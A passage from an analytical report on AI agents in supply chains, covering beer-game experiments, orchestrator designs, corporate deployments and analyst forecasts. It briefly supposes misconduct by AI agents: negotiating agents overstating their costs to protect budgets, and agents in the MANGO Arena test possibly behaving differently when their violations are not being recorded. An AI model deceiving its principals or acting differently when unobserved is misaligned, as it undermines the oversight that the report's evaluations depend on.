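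An orchestrator can work with less detail, since it only needs information about what each function can offer. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (Lee, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Hitachi America. The orchestrator passes parts of a planner's question to specialist agents for database queries, charts, performance measures and forecasts. These agents never communicate with each other. They save their results in files and send the orchestrator a short summary, which leaves a record of which agent produced what.

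The Hitachi researchers compared this orchestrated team with a single agent whose prompt contained all the specialists' instructions. They asked both systems 100 questions about a simulated chain with one supplier, one warehouse and ten shops, and repeated the test five times. With OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering, both designs scored above 90 percent and the single agent was slightly ahead. With GPT-4.1, which doesn't, both scored around 65 percent and the orchestrated team was slightly ahead and more consistent. The single agent read about four times as much text, because it received every specialist's instructions each time. Another language model marked the answers, and a human expert fully agreed with it in 17 of 20 cases.

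This is a direct comparison of the two designs on supply chain work, but the agents only answered questions. None placed an order or had a departmental target to meet. The result is useful for estimating running costs, but much less useful for predicting what happens when procurement and logistics have conflicting goals.

Summaries can leave out details the orchestrator needs. If the plant's logistics agent reports only that 4,000 parts can arrive by air for $24,000, the orchestrator cannot find the plan that flies in 1,000. It needs the price per part and the range of possible quantities. A master's thesis by Salerno (2026) proposes a similar hub for cross-functional supply chain work that uses fixed logic as the orchestrator. Fixed logic would handle conflicts more predictably, though someone would still have to choose the rules.

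Negotiating agents can keep most of their data private, but they need a way to share the gains. Compared with flying in everything, the $14,000 plan saves logistics $24,000 but costs procurement $9,000 and production $5,000. A procurement agent instructed to keep prices low would refuse it. If logistics could transfer $9,000 to procurement and $5,000 to production, both would break even and logistics would still save $10,000. This only works if the agents report their costs honestly, and an agent with a budget to protect has an incentive to overstate them.

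Bargaining also takes time. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the study's assumptions about how delay reduces the value of a deal, the extra rounds used up between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains. Departments of one company have less to hide from each other than a buyer and a seller do, and a plant with six days of stock has time for a few extra messages. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, while the strongest never did. For a company using cheap models, this is a more serious problem than the delay.

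### Do agents that share or negotiate run a chain better?

*Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) studied how language-model agents could automate the agreements companies must reach on matters such as stock levels and delivery times, and tested the idea on an inventory problem. *Flowr* reports that agents that sought consensus reduced the bullwhip effect more than traditional restocking policies did. It also notes that the agents represented separate companies, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about departments within a single company.

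A smaller bullwhip effect does not guarantee lower costs, because a supply chain can keep its orders steady by holding a lot of stock or letting customers wait. A factory manager who pays for overtime might welcome this trade-off, but a finance director probably wouldn't.

The information agents share also makes a difference. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, ran the beer game with agents that told their neighbours what they had ordered and why. In a second version, each agent also told its neighbours how its order would change if conditions changed. For example, it might order 15 more units if demand rose by 10 percent. The software combined these messages into shared settings, such as a target stock level, that guided the next round of orders.

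When customer demand doubled in round 4, the second group settled down within three or four rounds, while the first took more than ten. Total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. The extra message helps because a large order could mean either that demand has risen for good or that the retailer is refilling its shelves once. Chopra and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, and ran each configuration only three to five times, so the size of the saving is uncertain. They also compared their method with free-form messages, but not with an orchestrator that sees the whole chain.

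Dhar (2025), in *The Collaboration Paradox*, set out to test whether "collaborative" agents calm the bullwhip effect or make it worse. The simulated chain has a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer, whose customers buy an average of 10 units a day for 150 days. On day 60 one of four things goes wrong:

- The supplier's production time doubles for 20 days.
- Shipments to the manufacturer take longer for 15 days.
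- Customer demand rises by half for 20 days.
- The manufacturer loses 70 percent of its stock.

Dhar ran each case 30 times with a fixed order-up-to policy and 30 times with a "selfish" agent at the manufacturer, which could place large emergency orders. Both the policy and the agent met only 11 to 12 percent of customer demand in most cases. The agent helped only after stock was lost, when it met 17 percent of demand and reduced costs by 28 percent. In the collaborative versions, the manufacturer ordered on behalf of the whole chain. The early collaborative versions did worse, often meeting less than 5 percent of demand.

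A gap in the program caused this failure, which Dhar calls a paradox and describes as hoarding by the manufacturer. The retailer had stopped ordering because the manufacturer now ordered for everyone, but the program didn't instruct the manufacturer to send the goods on. The failure is therefore not evidence that language models hoard stock when they cooperate. Later versions failed because they miscounted the inventory position. A company that merges functions could leave a similar gap if it moves ordering to a new agent and forgets that the old purchase request also prompted someone to book the truck.

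Dhar reports costs and the share of demand met but not how much orders varied, so the bullwhip question also remains unanswered. The fixed order-up-to policy is also a weak benchmark because it leaves 88 percent of demand unmet, which almost certainly means that its target was badly chosen or that there is a fault elsewhere in the simulation.

Dhar's final version sent goods on to the retailer and met all demand during a transport disruption. However, its stock targets came from a text that Dhar had written for the agent to look up, and ordinary code turned the response strategy into numbers in place of the language model. Dhar ran each of three strategies only once. The success is much stronger evidence for the value of a working restocking rule than for that of language models.

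Total cost was also a misleading measure of performance because the penalty for unmet demand was too low. The cheapest successful strategy cost $15,363, while the fixed policy cost an average of $13,791 in the same kind of disruption but met less than 12 percent of demand. A joint system designed to minimise total cost could therefore have done so by leaving most demand unmet.

### Central and decentralised teams in other kinds of work

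Several recent studies compare ways of organising agent teams more carefully than the supply chain experiments do, but they use general tasks such as coding and reasoning. None of the studies below had agents buy parts or book freight.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming tasks. Some teams received fixed assignments in advance, and others divided the work themselves. The median team with fixed assignments worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-organised team worked 0.88 times as fast. Self-organised teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with fixed assignments. Their agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the work they depended on was finished. A similar mistake in a supply chain would be to fly in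 parts that a colleague has already bought.

But teams with fixed assignments spent longer waiting for their slowest member, because nobody else could take over the task. The setup also favored central control, since the researchers assigned the tasks themselves and no orchestrating agent had to work out a good division.

Other results concern what information each agent can see. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), agents could send messages only to their direct neighbours, and they reached consensus only when every agent was connected to every other. Connecting them all is easy for three departments but much harder for a long chain of companies. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), the best of four arrangements had agents work in sequence, each seeing the finished work of those before it. Seeing what other agents intended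 to do was less useful because their intentions could change. Goods may take weeks to arrive, so a supply chain can't always wait for finished work. This may be why conditional plans helped so much in the beer game.

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen arrangements on reasoning problems, from fully central to fully decentralised. In five of six settings, one of the mixed arrangements had the highest average accuracy. This is weak evidence for mixing, because thirteen of the fifteen arrangements were mixed. If all fifteen were equally good, a mixed one would still be expected to come first in about five settings out of six. The finding that no arrangement was best in every setting is more useful.

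The results most relevant to the plant come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budget. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate questions. On a planning game in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks, a level that newer models pass more often.

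Choosing among the flight, the second supplier and the schedule change is closer to the planning game, because each choice changes the value of the others, while collecting quotes from six carriers is closer to the financial analysis. On this evidence, it makes sense for a company to have function agents gather the options and a single agent or solver choose among them.

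## How much of this is running in companies today?

Some companies already let AI agents quote freight prices, book delivery slots and assign drivers without asking anyone. Very few describe a system that acts across planning, procurement and logistics. Six large companies have published enough to show roughly what their software does. The software at Amazon, Walmart, C.H. Robinson and DHL takes some actions by itself, while in the published examples from Microsoft and Dow it mostly recommends actions or flags problems. Almost all the reported results come from the companies themselves or from firms that sell them software.

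### Amazon's automated buying

Amazon handed much of its buying to software years before language-model agents existed. Its vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's product each warehouse should hold, negotiate the price and place the orders. In 2012 Amazon's leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

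Standard forecasting methods worked on perhaps 1,000 high-volume products but failed on products that sold only occasionally, and Amazon had 20 million products to forecast. Its machine-learning team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the result with what staff had done. Once the forecasts were good enough, vendor managers began to see them as advice. In 2015 the programme became "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers set high targets for the share of decisions staff should leave entirely to the software.

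At first, vendor managers at Amazon could easily overrule the software. If a brand was about to start an advertising campaign that the software hadn't accounted for, the manager ordered more. Later, managers had to justify every override, which made them reluctant to override it, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times (2018). Some overrides also needed a senior manager's approval. Around 2016, Amazon moved negotiations over short promotions called "lightning deals" to a web portal, which automatically accepted or rejected suppliers' offers and set the number of units to buy.

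Former employees told Kantrowitz and Bloomberg that the software did the job better than people, but neither account gives a figure for the improvement.

The job of Amazon's vendor managers shrank. One employee asked at a meeting whether the staff were working themselves out of a job, and the presenter eventually agreed that fewer people would be involved. Amazon said it aimed to move people to new products rather than eliminate jobs. Kantrowitz, in TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers with inventive new roles*, found former vendor managers surprisingly unworried. Bloomberg reported departures and reassignments among senior executives, and a rare round of layoffs in 2018.

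Amazon would have needed fewer buyers even without automation, because by 2015 independent sellers on its marketplace were selling more than its own retail team. It has since made much larger cuts, eliminating about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Those cuts covered corporate staff in general, so they are poor evidence of how automated buying affected buyers.

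### Agents that arrange freight

C.H. Robinson, an American company that manages about 37 million shipments a year for other businesses, has the largest set of agents of the six. In March, it reported that hundreds of agents were working under one orchestrator, on tasks from pricing a shipment to invoicing for it (C.H. Robinson, 2026).

Slides that C.H. Robinson (2026) presented in May show how the company divides work between agents and employees. When a customer emails to ask for a price, an agent gets one from the company's pricing engine and emails it back, typically within 32 seconds. Other agents turn emailed requests into orders in about 90 seconds and book pickup and delivery times. If nobody has confirmed a pickup, an agent asks the carrier what happened, records the answer and works out the next step. Employees set the pricing strategy for each customer, set up the models for orders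 and appointments, give feedback and handle exceptions. A customer can therefore receive a price that no employee has seen, and if it is too low, C.H. Robinson may lose money on the shipment.

The clearest gain is in the number of quote requests answered. C.H. Robinson's main North American division gets about 600,000 a year, and its staff used to answer 60 to 65 percent of them, the company's chief financial officer says in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*. The software answers all of them, which means at least 210,000 more replies a year. In its results for the end of 2025, the company also says it wants to "decouple headcount from volume growth", meaning that shipment volume would grow without a matching rise in staff.

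The evidence that customers' freight moves better is weaker. C.H. Robinson analysed truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found that those whose orders and appointments AI had handled reached the market 11 percent faster on average and had 7 percent better on-time pickup. These are associations, and the company doesn't explain how it chose the shipments it compared. If the agents got the simpler orders, those shipments would have gone more smoothly whoever handled them.

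In October C.H. Robinson extended its agents to international freight, where they cut the time to produce a quote from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

DHL Supply Chain, which runs warehouses and transport for other companies, uses agents from the start-up HappyRobot to make phone calls and answer emails. The agents schedule appointments, check where drivers are and coordinate urgent warehouse work, while staff deal with the exceptions. DHL Group's *DHL boosts operational efficiency and customer communications with HappyRobot’s AI Agents* (2025) describes deployments aimed at hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of minutes of calls a year. It also claims a "measurable impact" on manual effort and response times, but gives no measurements of either.

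### Walmart's stock and deliveries

Walmart's Self-Healing Inventory system finds stores with too much of a product and redirects supply to stores that need it, without needing a person to approve each move. Walmart (2025) reported in July that the system had saved more than $55 million, but did not give the period or the basis for comparison. In the same announcement, Walmart applied the word "agentic" to a much less autonomous tool that lets staff ask questions such as which items were missing from a delivery. The label therefore doesn't reliably show how much a company's software does by itself.

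By December, Walmart (2025) was describing agents that do act. When a customer orders online, software picks the store or warehouse to supply the goods, based on speed, cost and availability. Separate agents then handle routes, timing and driver assignments, and adjust the plan if traffic builds up or another order comes in nearby. Walmart says people remain "in the loop" but does not say which decisions they approve. It reports faster and more reliable delivery but does not compare the results with deliveries planned another way.

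In a larger emergency, such as a sudden fire, Walmart's systems propose actions and employees carry them out, the company's head of supply chain technology told CFO Dive (2026). So Walmart has automated the thousands of small choices it makes every day, while people still act on the rare events that could stop a warehouse. That division seems sensible, but we can learn little from the software's success with routine deliveries about how it would handle the plant's missing shipment.

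### Microsoft and Dow

Microsoft's supply chain buys parts from more than 200 suppliers and delivers servers to more than 400 data centres. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0* reported more than 25 AI agents and applications in use across the company's supply chains. A month later, *AI-Driven Supply Chain*, a presentation by a director in Microsoft's cloud supply chain (Bitiukov, 2026), reported more than 70 "developed and deployed" and a goal of more than 100 for 2026. Both totals include applications as well as agents, so they may use different definitions.

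Microsoft describes three of its supply chain agents. One simulates demand for server rack parts other than the computers, one forecasts how much storage space spare parts will need, and one compares routes and transport modes and recommends how to ship. All three produce information that people can act on, but only the spare-parts agent comes close to acting itself. Microsoft says it "proactively mitigates" shortages of space or stock but doesn't explain how.

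Microsoft also says that AI in logistics saves its teams "hundreds of hours each month". A full-time employee works roughly 160 hours a month, so even 800 hours would equal the work of five people. That is a small saving for a supply chain of this size, though it doesn't include any benefit from better decisions.

Dow, the American chemicals company, uses an agent to check freight bills. It receives more than 100,000 shipping invoices a year as PDF files, some of them 20 pages long. According to Microsoft, which supplied the software, the agent picks these out of incoming email, compares the charges with the negotiated rates and marks discrepancies on a dashboard. Employees then investigate with a second agent that answers questions. In an early test on 43,000 past shipments, this second agent found a surcharge of $30,000 where about $5,000 was typical. Neither agent disputes a bill or withholds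 a payment, so an error wastes some of an employee's time but does little other harm.

Microsoft's claims about Dow's savings have become firmer without any new evidence. Microsoft first wrote that Dow anticipated saving millions of dollars in the first year after extending the system to all its shipping. By March 2026, it said the agents were "saving the company millions", but gave no exact figure or method of calculation. It also wrote that the agents review thousands of invoices a day, but 100,000 PDFs a year is about 270 a day. The agents may now read other kinds of invoice, but Microsoft doesn't say so.

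### How many of these systems are cross-functional?

None of the six companies describes a system that clearly has authority to act in all three functions.

| Company | Planning | Procurement | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Hands off the Wheel) | Forecasts demand and places stock | Orders goods and settles some deals | No freight booking described |
| Walmart | Moves surplus stock between stores | Not part of these systems | Chooses site, route and driver |
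| C.H. Robinson | None for the customer's stock | None for the customer's goods | Quotes, books and tracks freight |
| DHL Supply Chain | None described | None described | Schedules and chases by phone and email |
| Microsoft | Forecasts and simulates | Agents listed, authority unclear | Recommends shipments |
| Dow | None described | None described | Flags errors in freight bills |

Amazon comes closest to this kind of system, because its software forecasts demand, decides where stock should go and buys it. But that software was built for a fixed set of decisions, such as changing a quantity or rejecting an offer, and lacks an agent's wider choice of responses. Walmart instead connects decisions about where stock sits with delivery. It has also used software to negotiate with suppliers, in separate campaigns covered later. JD.com's planning agent doesn't qualify, because it sends its recommended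 changes to staff.

Companies may also keep their most advanced systems secret, so the true number could be higher.

SAP, which sells supply chain software, reached a similar view earlier in *Agentic AI in the global supply chain*, which describes cross-functional agents as "hard to find in the wild". The undated article quotes a February 2025 estimate by an executive at FourKites, another supply chain software company. He had identified 33 types of supply chain agent and thought about a quarter were really in use. He said agents weren't yet interacting with each other across the supply chain, but might be in six months.

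He was partly right. By the end of 2025, Walmart had agents for routes and drivers working together, and in March 2026 C.H. Robinson described an orchestrator over its agents. But both companies' agents coordinate work within logistics. SAP's observation has been more accurate about action across departments.

Later examples that reach across departments still seem to keep a person in the decision. Microsoft says that Uniper, a German energy company, uses software that plans which components it needs and takes actions in its ERP system, but also routes requests for approval. The consultancy BCG describes an unnamed consumer goods company whose agents recommend moving stock to shops or speeding up orders, while analysts make the critical decisions. BCG's *From Copilots to Enterprise Transformation* (2026) reports that the share of products in stock rose by 2 to 4 percent and the share of orders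 filled by 4 to 10 percent. BCG drew these figures from its own consulting work and doesn't say what it compared them with.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys cover far more companies than these case studies, but they rarely record whether an agent acts without a person. The research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 509 supply chain leaders in October 2025. Gartner (2026) reported in March that they expected changes in ways of working driven by AI, including agents, to influence supply chain performance more than anything else over the next two years. These are predictions, so they don't show how many companies use agents now. Gartner also says that many supply chain chiefs are adopting agentic AI or plan to within two years, but this groups companies that use it with those that only intend to.

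Gartner's estimate of actual adoption of agentic features is much lower, at 5 percent of companies using supply chain software in 2025.

BCG, looking at AI more broadly, estimates that fewer than 25 percent of companies show "AI maturity at scale" in their supply chains and that only about 30 percent report measurable value from AI in planning. It draws on two surveys from 2025, one with 1,250 respondents across many business functions and one with 181 on supply chain planning. The 30 percent matches the share who found value in the most successful single use, cleaning up basic product and supplier records. For agents that assist planners, the share was 23 percent. Respondents could choose several uses, so the share who found value in at least one may be higher than 30 percent.

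A company that uses AI only to forecast sales could count towards BCG's totals, so they don't show how many companies let software place orders. BCG and Gartner also sell advice on adopting AI, and a gap between investment and results gives companies a reason to hire them.

### What the forecasts leave undefined

Gartner predicts that AI will resolve 60 percent of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. Its announcement doesn't define "disruption," "resolve" or "human intervention," and it gives no current figure.

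The answer depends heavily on whether every disruption counts equally. Suppose a company has 100 disruptions in a year. Ninety are late deliveries that cost $2,000 each, and ten are supplier failures that cost $500,000 each. If software handles 60 of the late deliveries, it covers 60 percent of the disruptions but only about 2 percent of their total cost. Companies that follow Gartner's advice to limit full automation to low-risk decisions for now are likely to see this kind of result at first.

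"Resolved" is just as vague. If the plant stopped the line and waited for its late parts, the disruption would eventually end without human intervention, but nobody would call that a success. A useful definition would set a deadline and a maximum cost, and would require that the fix not cause a shortage elsewhere.

The company would also have to decide whether it counts as human intervention when someone approved the spending limit beforehand or a supplier's sales clerk found the replacement parts. Without knowing today's percentage, it is hard to judge how much would have to change. The percentage may already be well above zero, because ordinary reorder rules cover many small shortages without anyone noticing. It could also rise because better monitoring detects more minor delays, which software then handles automatically.

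In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that spending on supply chain software with agentic AI would grow from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030, nearly doubling every year. But the total includes software with AI assistants and simple agents. Gartner expects buyers to start treating an assistant as a basic requirement, so a company could add to the $53 billion just by replacing its planning software, even if a person still had to approve every purchase order.

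In May, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2030 half of the cross-functional supply chain products vendors sell would use agents to carry out decisions autonomously. Gartner also expects 60 percent of companies using supply chain software to have adopted agentic features by then, but it warns that deployment will lag behind what is on sale because companies' data, operations and staff won't be ready.

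In November, Gartner (2025) announced that autonomous planning had passed the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" on its Hype Cycle, a chart that places new technologies in five phases of maturity. This means Gartner thinks the most exaggerated hopes are over, but it doesn't measure how many companies use the technology. Gartner said some companies are held back because they can't see how the software reaches its plans and don't trust the results. It placed agentic AI in the first of the five phases, before the peak.

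## Do AI agents manage a supply chain well, and do they do it consistently?

In simulated supply chains, recent language-model agents have lower average costs than student teams, but their costs can double from one run of the same situation to the next. Most of the evidence comes from the beer game, a classroom exercise in which four players each run one stage of a supply chain.

### Four agents against twelve student teams

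Long and colleagues put the same language model in all four roles. Each week, every agent sees its own stock, its unfilled orders, the order it has just received, and its last order and delivery. It then replies with the number of cases it wants to order. Customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. The researchers ran each setting 30 times and compared the costs with those of 12 teams from Georgia Tech, more than 100 students in all.

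The best agents' costs averaged $652 over 20 weeks, 80 percent less than the students' average of $3,207. These agents used Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, according to the paper's main text, though the appendix lists the model as Qwen2.5 3B. The next best agents used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and averaged $1,063.

A few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. The researchers left out one team that spent $208,920, but four of the other 11 still spent more than $4,700. Compared with the median team, which spent $1,735, the saving is still large at 62 percent, and $652 is also less than the $695.50 the best student team spent. GPT-5 mini did less well, averaging $2,142 without any help. Long and colleagues count this as better than human performance, but seven of the 11 teams spent less.

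The agents may also have had an unfair advantage. Their instructions identify the task as the Beer Distribution Game, and customer demand follows the standard pattern that teachers have used for decades. A model trained on text about the game could predict that demand is about to double.

### What lowered the cost

Changing the model made the biggest difference. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 percent, and replacing Llama 3.3 with Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82 percent. Model size doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and had the highest costs, at $11,743. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues report in an earlier article on the same experiment, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, that the newer models often followed an order-up-to policy without being told to. The older ones often couldn't give a coherent reason for their orders.

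Capping agents' total spending at twice total customer demand also helped, because it stopped them from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock. Average costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 39 percent for GPT-4o mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen they fell by only 3 percent in the 20-week game, which could easily be chance. The researchers could set this cap because they already knew what customers would buy. A company has to estimate demand, and if its estimate is too low, the cap will block orders it needs during a real surge.

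In another test, an orchestrator with access to data from the whole chain sent every agent that week's customer purchases but made no decisions. Costs fell by 18 percent for GPT-5 mini, 25 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, 7 percent for Qwen and 38 percent for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then added five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied. GPT-4o mini's costs fell further, to 69 percent below their original level, but the stronger models did worse than with the current week's figure alone. Long and colleagues think the extra information distracted these models.

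They also report that telling agents about stock and goods on order helped little and often made the bullwhip worse. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. They ran the beer game 32 times per setting with DeepSeek and GPT models, and sharing every player's stock and backlog reduced the variance of orders for all four models. In teams of only GPT-5 agents, for example, the median variance fell from 13.9 to 11.9. The effect seems to depend on the model and how the data reaches it, so a company would need to test this on its own system.

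Even the wording of the goal affected costs. Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 percent. They call the effect on stronger models negligible, but in their figures costs rose by 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for Qwen. Qwen's increase far exceeded the roughly 10 percent that the cap and the demand data had together saved. A company that edits its agent's instructions should test the new version as carefully as it would test a new model.

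### The same game, thirty times

Long and colleagues studied consistency in a longer, 25-week game. The last column in this table gives the standard deviation as a share of the average.

| Player | Average cost | Worst run | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
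| Qwen-3 4B after training on simulated games | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Every run had the same customer demand, instructions and starting stock. The runs differed because a language model generates its words partly at random. A company gets only one run, so the worst case matters as well as the average.

Student teams' costs varied even more, from $1,583 to $14,755 among the six teams that Long and colleagues counted in the 25-week game. But these were different teams, so the range doesn't show how much one team's costs would vary if it could replay the game without remembering the first attempt.

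The ordinary bullwhip effect compares one player's orders across the weeks of a single game. The agent bullwhip, as Long and colleagues define it, compares orders for the same week across repeated runs. Let q(k, t) be the order that player k places in week t, counting upwards from the retailer. The ratio is

Ψ(k, t) = Var[q(k, t)] / Var[q(k − 1, t)]

where both variances are taken across runs. Suppose the retailer's orders in week 15 have a variance of 2 across the 30 runs and the wholesaler's have a variance of 6. Then Ψ is 3, and any value above 1 means that the differences grow on their way up the chain.

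In the Qwen runs, the retailer's week-15 orders hardly differed from one run to the next. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew as the game went on. An unusually large order in week 3 leaves a player with more stock in week 7, which changes that week's order and, in turn, later ones. So the agents didn't become steadier with practice, even though they received feedback on their costs.

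### Separating the agents' variation from the customers'

Orders vary partly because customers do, and partly because an agent can respond differently to the same demand. The law of total variance splits the two:

Var(order) = Var(average order under each demand pattern) + average of Var(order under the same demand pattern)

Suppose a calm season and a busy season are equally likely. Over many runs, the factory orders an average of 8 cases in week 15 of a calm season and 12 in a busy one, so the first part, the variance between seasons, is 4. If its order also has a variance of 9 between runs of the same season, the total variance is 13. Steadier customer demand would reduce the 4 but not the 9, which comes from the agents.

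To isolate the second part, Long and colleagues fixed customer demand at four cases a week. Orders still differed between runs. The differences were slight at the retailer and much larger further up the chain, and they grew over the weeks.

People's orders also swing when customer demand is steady. In the game studied by Croson, Donohue and colleagues in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, demand was always four cases a week, every player knew it, and the game began in balance. Each player only had to pass on the order they received, yet orders still swung, and the swings grew larger further up the chain. This seemed to be partly because players didn't trust each other to order sensibly. The swings shrank when software following the best policy played the other three roles, and when players started with some spare stock. Even with the software as partners, most players still undercounted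 what they had on order.

Long and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why agents' errors grow. Each player follows an order-up-to policy but makes a random error in its target every week. If the error makes one order a case too large, the next order is a case too small, because the extra case is already on its way. An error with variance σ² therefore adds 2σ² to the variance of that player's orders. Each firm further up treats those orders as real demand and multiplies their variance by at least

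Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, and λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If all four players make errors with a variance of 1, the variance of orders is 2 at the retailer and at least 7.2 at the wholesaler, 20.7 at the distributor and 55.9 at the factory, even if customers buy the same amount every week.

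A smaller λ makes forecasts react more slowly and brings Γ closer to 1. This reduces the swings that come from customers, but the agents' errors still add up to about 8 at the factory in this example. The model allows negative orders and assumes that each week's error is independent of the last, which is unrealistic. We can use it to explain why the differences grow, but not to predict how large they will be in a real chain.

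### Why a majority vote did not help

A common way to make a model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order, but neither made the orders noticeably steadier. Using the median instead of the most frequent answer gave similar results.

Voting works when a model usually gives a good answer and occasionally a bad one. Long and colleagues argue that Qwen had no stable ordering policy. It overreacted to unfilled orders or failed to account for goods already in transit, so asking it 100 times mostly repeats the same mistake.

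That explains why the orders stayed poor, but not why they still differed between runs. The agents start every run with identical information, so the runs would stay identical if one order size clearly won every vote. They can diverge only when two or more order sizes are nearly tied and chance decides the winner. After that, the runs have different amounts of stock, so the agents are voting on different situations.

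### Training the model on simulated games

Since voting failed, the researchers changed the model itself. They used a method called group relative policy optimisation, which repeats four steps:

1. The current model plays a group of games in all four seats, with randomly drawn customer demand.
2. For each order, the software adds up that player's costs from that week to the end of the game, since an order's effects take weeks to appear.
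3. It compares this total with the same player's total from the same week in the other games. If the wholesaler's costs from week 6 onwards are $200 in one game and average $250 across the group, that order did better than average.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better orders more likely and the worse ones less likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its original version.

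All four positions in the chain share one model during training, so it learns from each of them. Afterwards, each position gets its own copy, which receives information only about that position's stock and orders.

Long and colleagues then tested the trained model on the standard demand pattern. Its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353, and the spread in its costs fell from 26 to 13 percent. No order reached 100 cases, but that is a high threshold when customers buy eight cases a week.

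The spending cap made the untrained model's results just as consistent, with a spread of 12 percent, but its average cost was still about 30 percent higher than the trained model's. Combining the cap with training brought only a small further gain. The cap is therefore the obvious first step for a company that rents a model it cannot retrain.

Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each seat, using only that seat's costs. Orders became slightly steadier, but extreme ones remained, and the average cost was higher than with no training. They conclude that good training needs cost information from the whole chain.

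Their own results show that selfish scoring cannot be the whole reason separate training failed. They tried four ways of scoring orders in the shared model, and the best one charged each player only for its own costs. A more likely explanation is that each separate model learned from a single position while the other three players kept changing. The shared model's advantage seems to come from learning from every position.

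Lessons from one role are easier to apply to another in the beer game than in a company. All four roles in the game place the same kind of order, so what a model learns as the wholesaler is useful to the factory. In a company, a lesson about ordering parts may be much less useful to an agent that books trucks.

### MANGO Arena: newer models, wider swings

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three newer small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in a different game. Each agent runs one of four companies in a supply chain, from a retailer to a supplier that makes the goods. It can't spend cash it doesn't have or order more than 60 units at once, and it loses any sale it can't fill. Each game lasts 12 periods. Customers buy about 12 units per period, and orders normally take three periods to arrive. In half the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock in period 5 and halts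 its production for three periods.

All three models amplified the swings in customer demand. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, and the variance of the supplier's production orders was 13 to 179 times that of demand. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical swing in production orders was roughly 4 to 13 times as wide as in customer demand.

Amar ran two fixed rules for comparison. An order-up-to rule that kept updating its forecast also did badly at the supplier, where its ratio was 41 without the fire and 120 with it. The other rule ordered whatever the customer had just ordered. Its ratios stayed around 1 or below, except for 6.6 at the supplier during the fire, and it met all customer demand.

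The agents also served customers well, filling at least 94 percent of demand in every game, so a shopper would hardly have noticed the swings. But in five of six comparisons, the chain as a whole scored lower with agents than with the fixed rules.

Most of the amplification came from batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions. One typical retailer run by Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. Ordering had no fixed cost, so the retailer gained nothing by waiting. The agents' explanations suggest that they kept track of goods on the way but let stock run down and then reordered in bursts.

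The agents mostly followed the rules. Amar's software blocked 9 of 864 orders, eight of them because the company couldn't pay, and a keyword search found no proposals for secret payments between companies. But the agents knew that the software was recording violations, so they might behave differently without it.

Some of the orders recorded as the agents' decisions were software failures. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's returned no usable answer. DeepSeek had reached its output limit, and Luna had exceeded the number of requests allowed per minute. The game recorded each failure as an order of zero and as a broken rule, which made the agents look more erratic than they were. Amar then raised the output limit and slowed the requests, but DeepSeek still failed seven times after using its entire allowance on hidden reasoning.

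A company could easily make the same mistake. If its purchasing software treats a missing answer as "buy nothing", an agent's crash will look like a decision not to order, and the problem may go unnoticed until the shelves are empty. The software should record the failure separately and use a fallback, such as the ordinary reorder rule.

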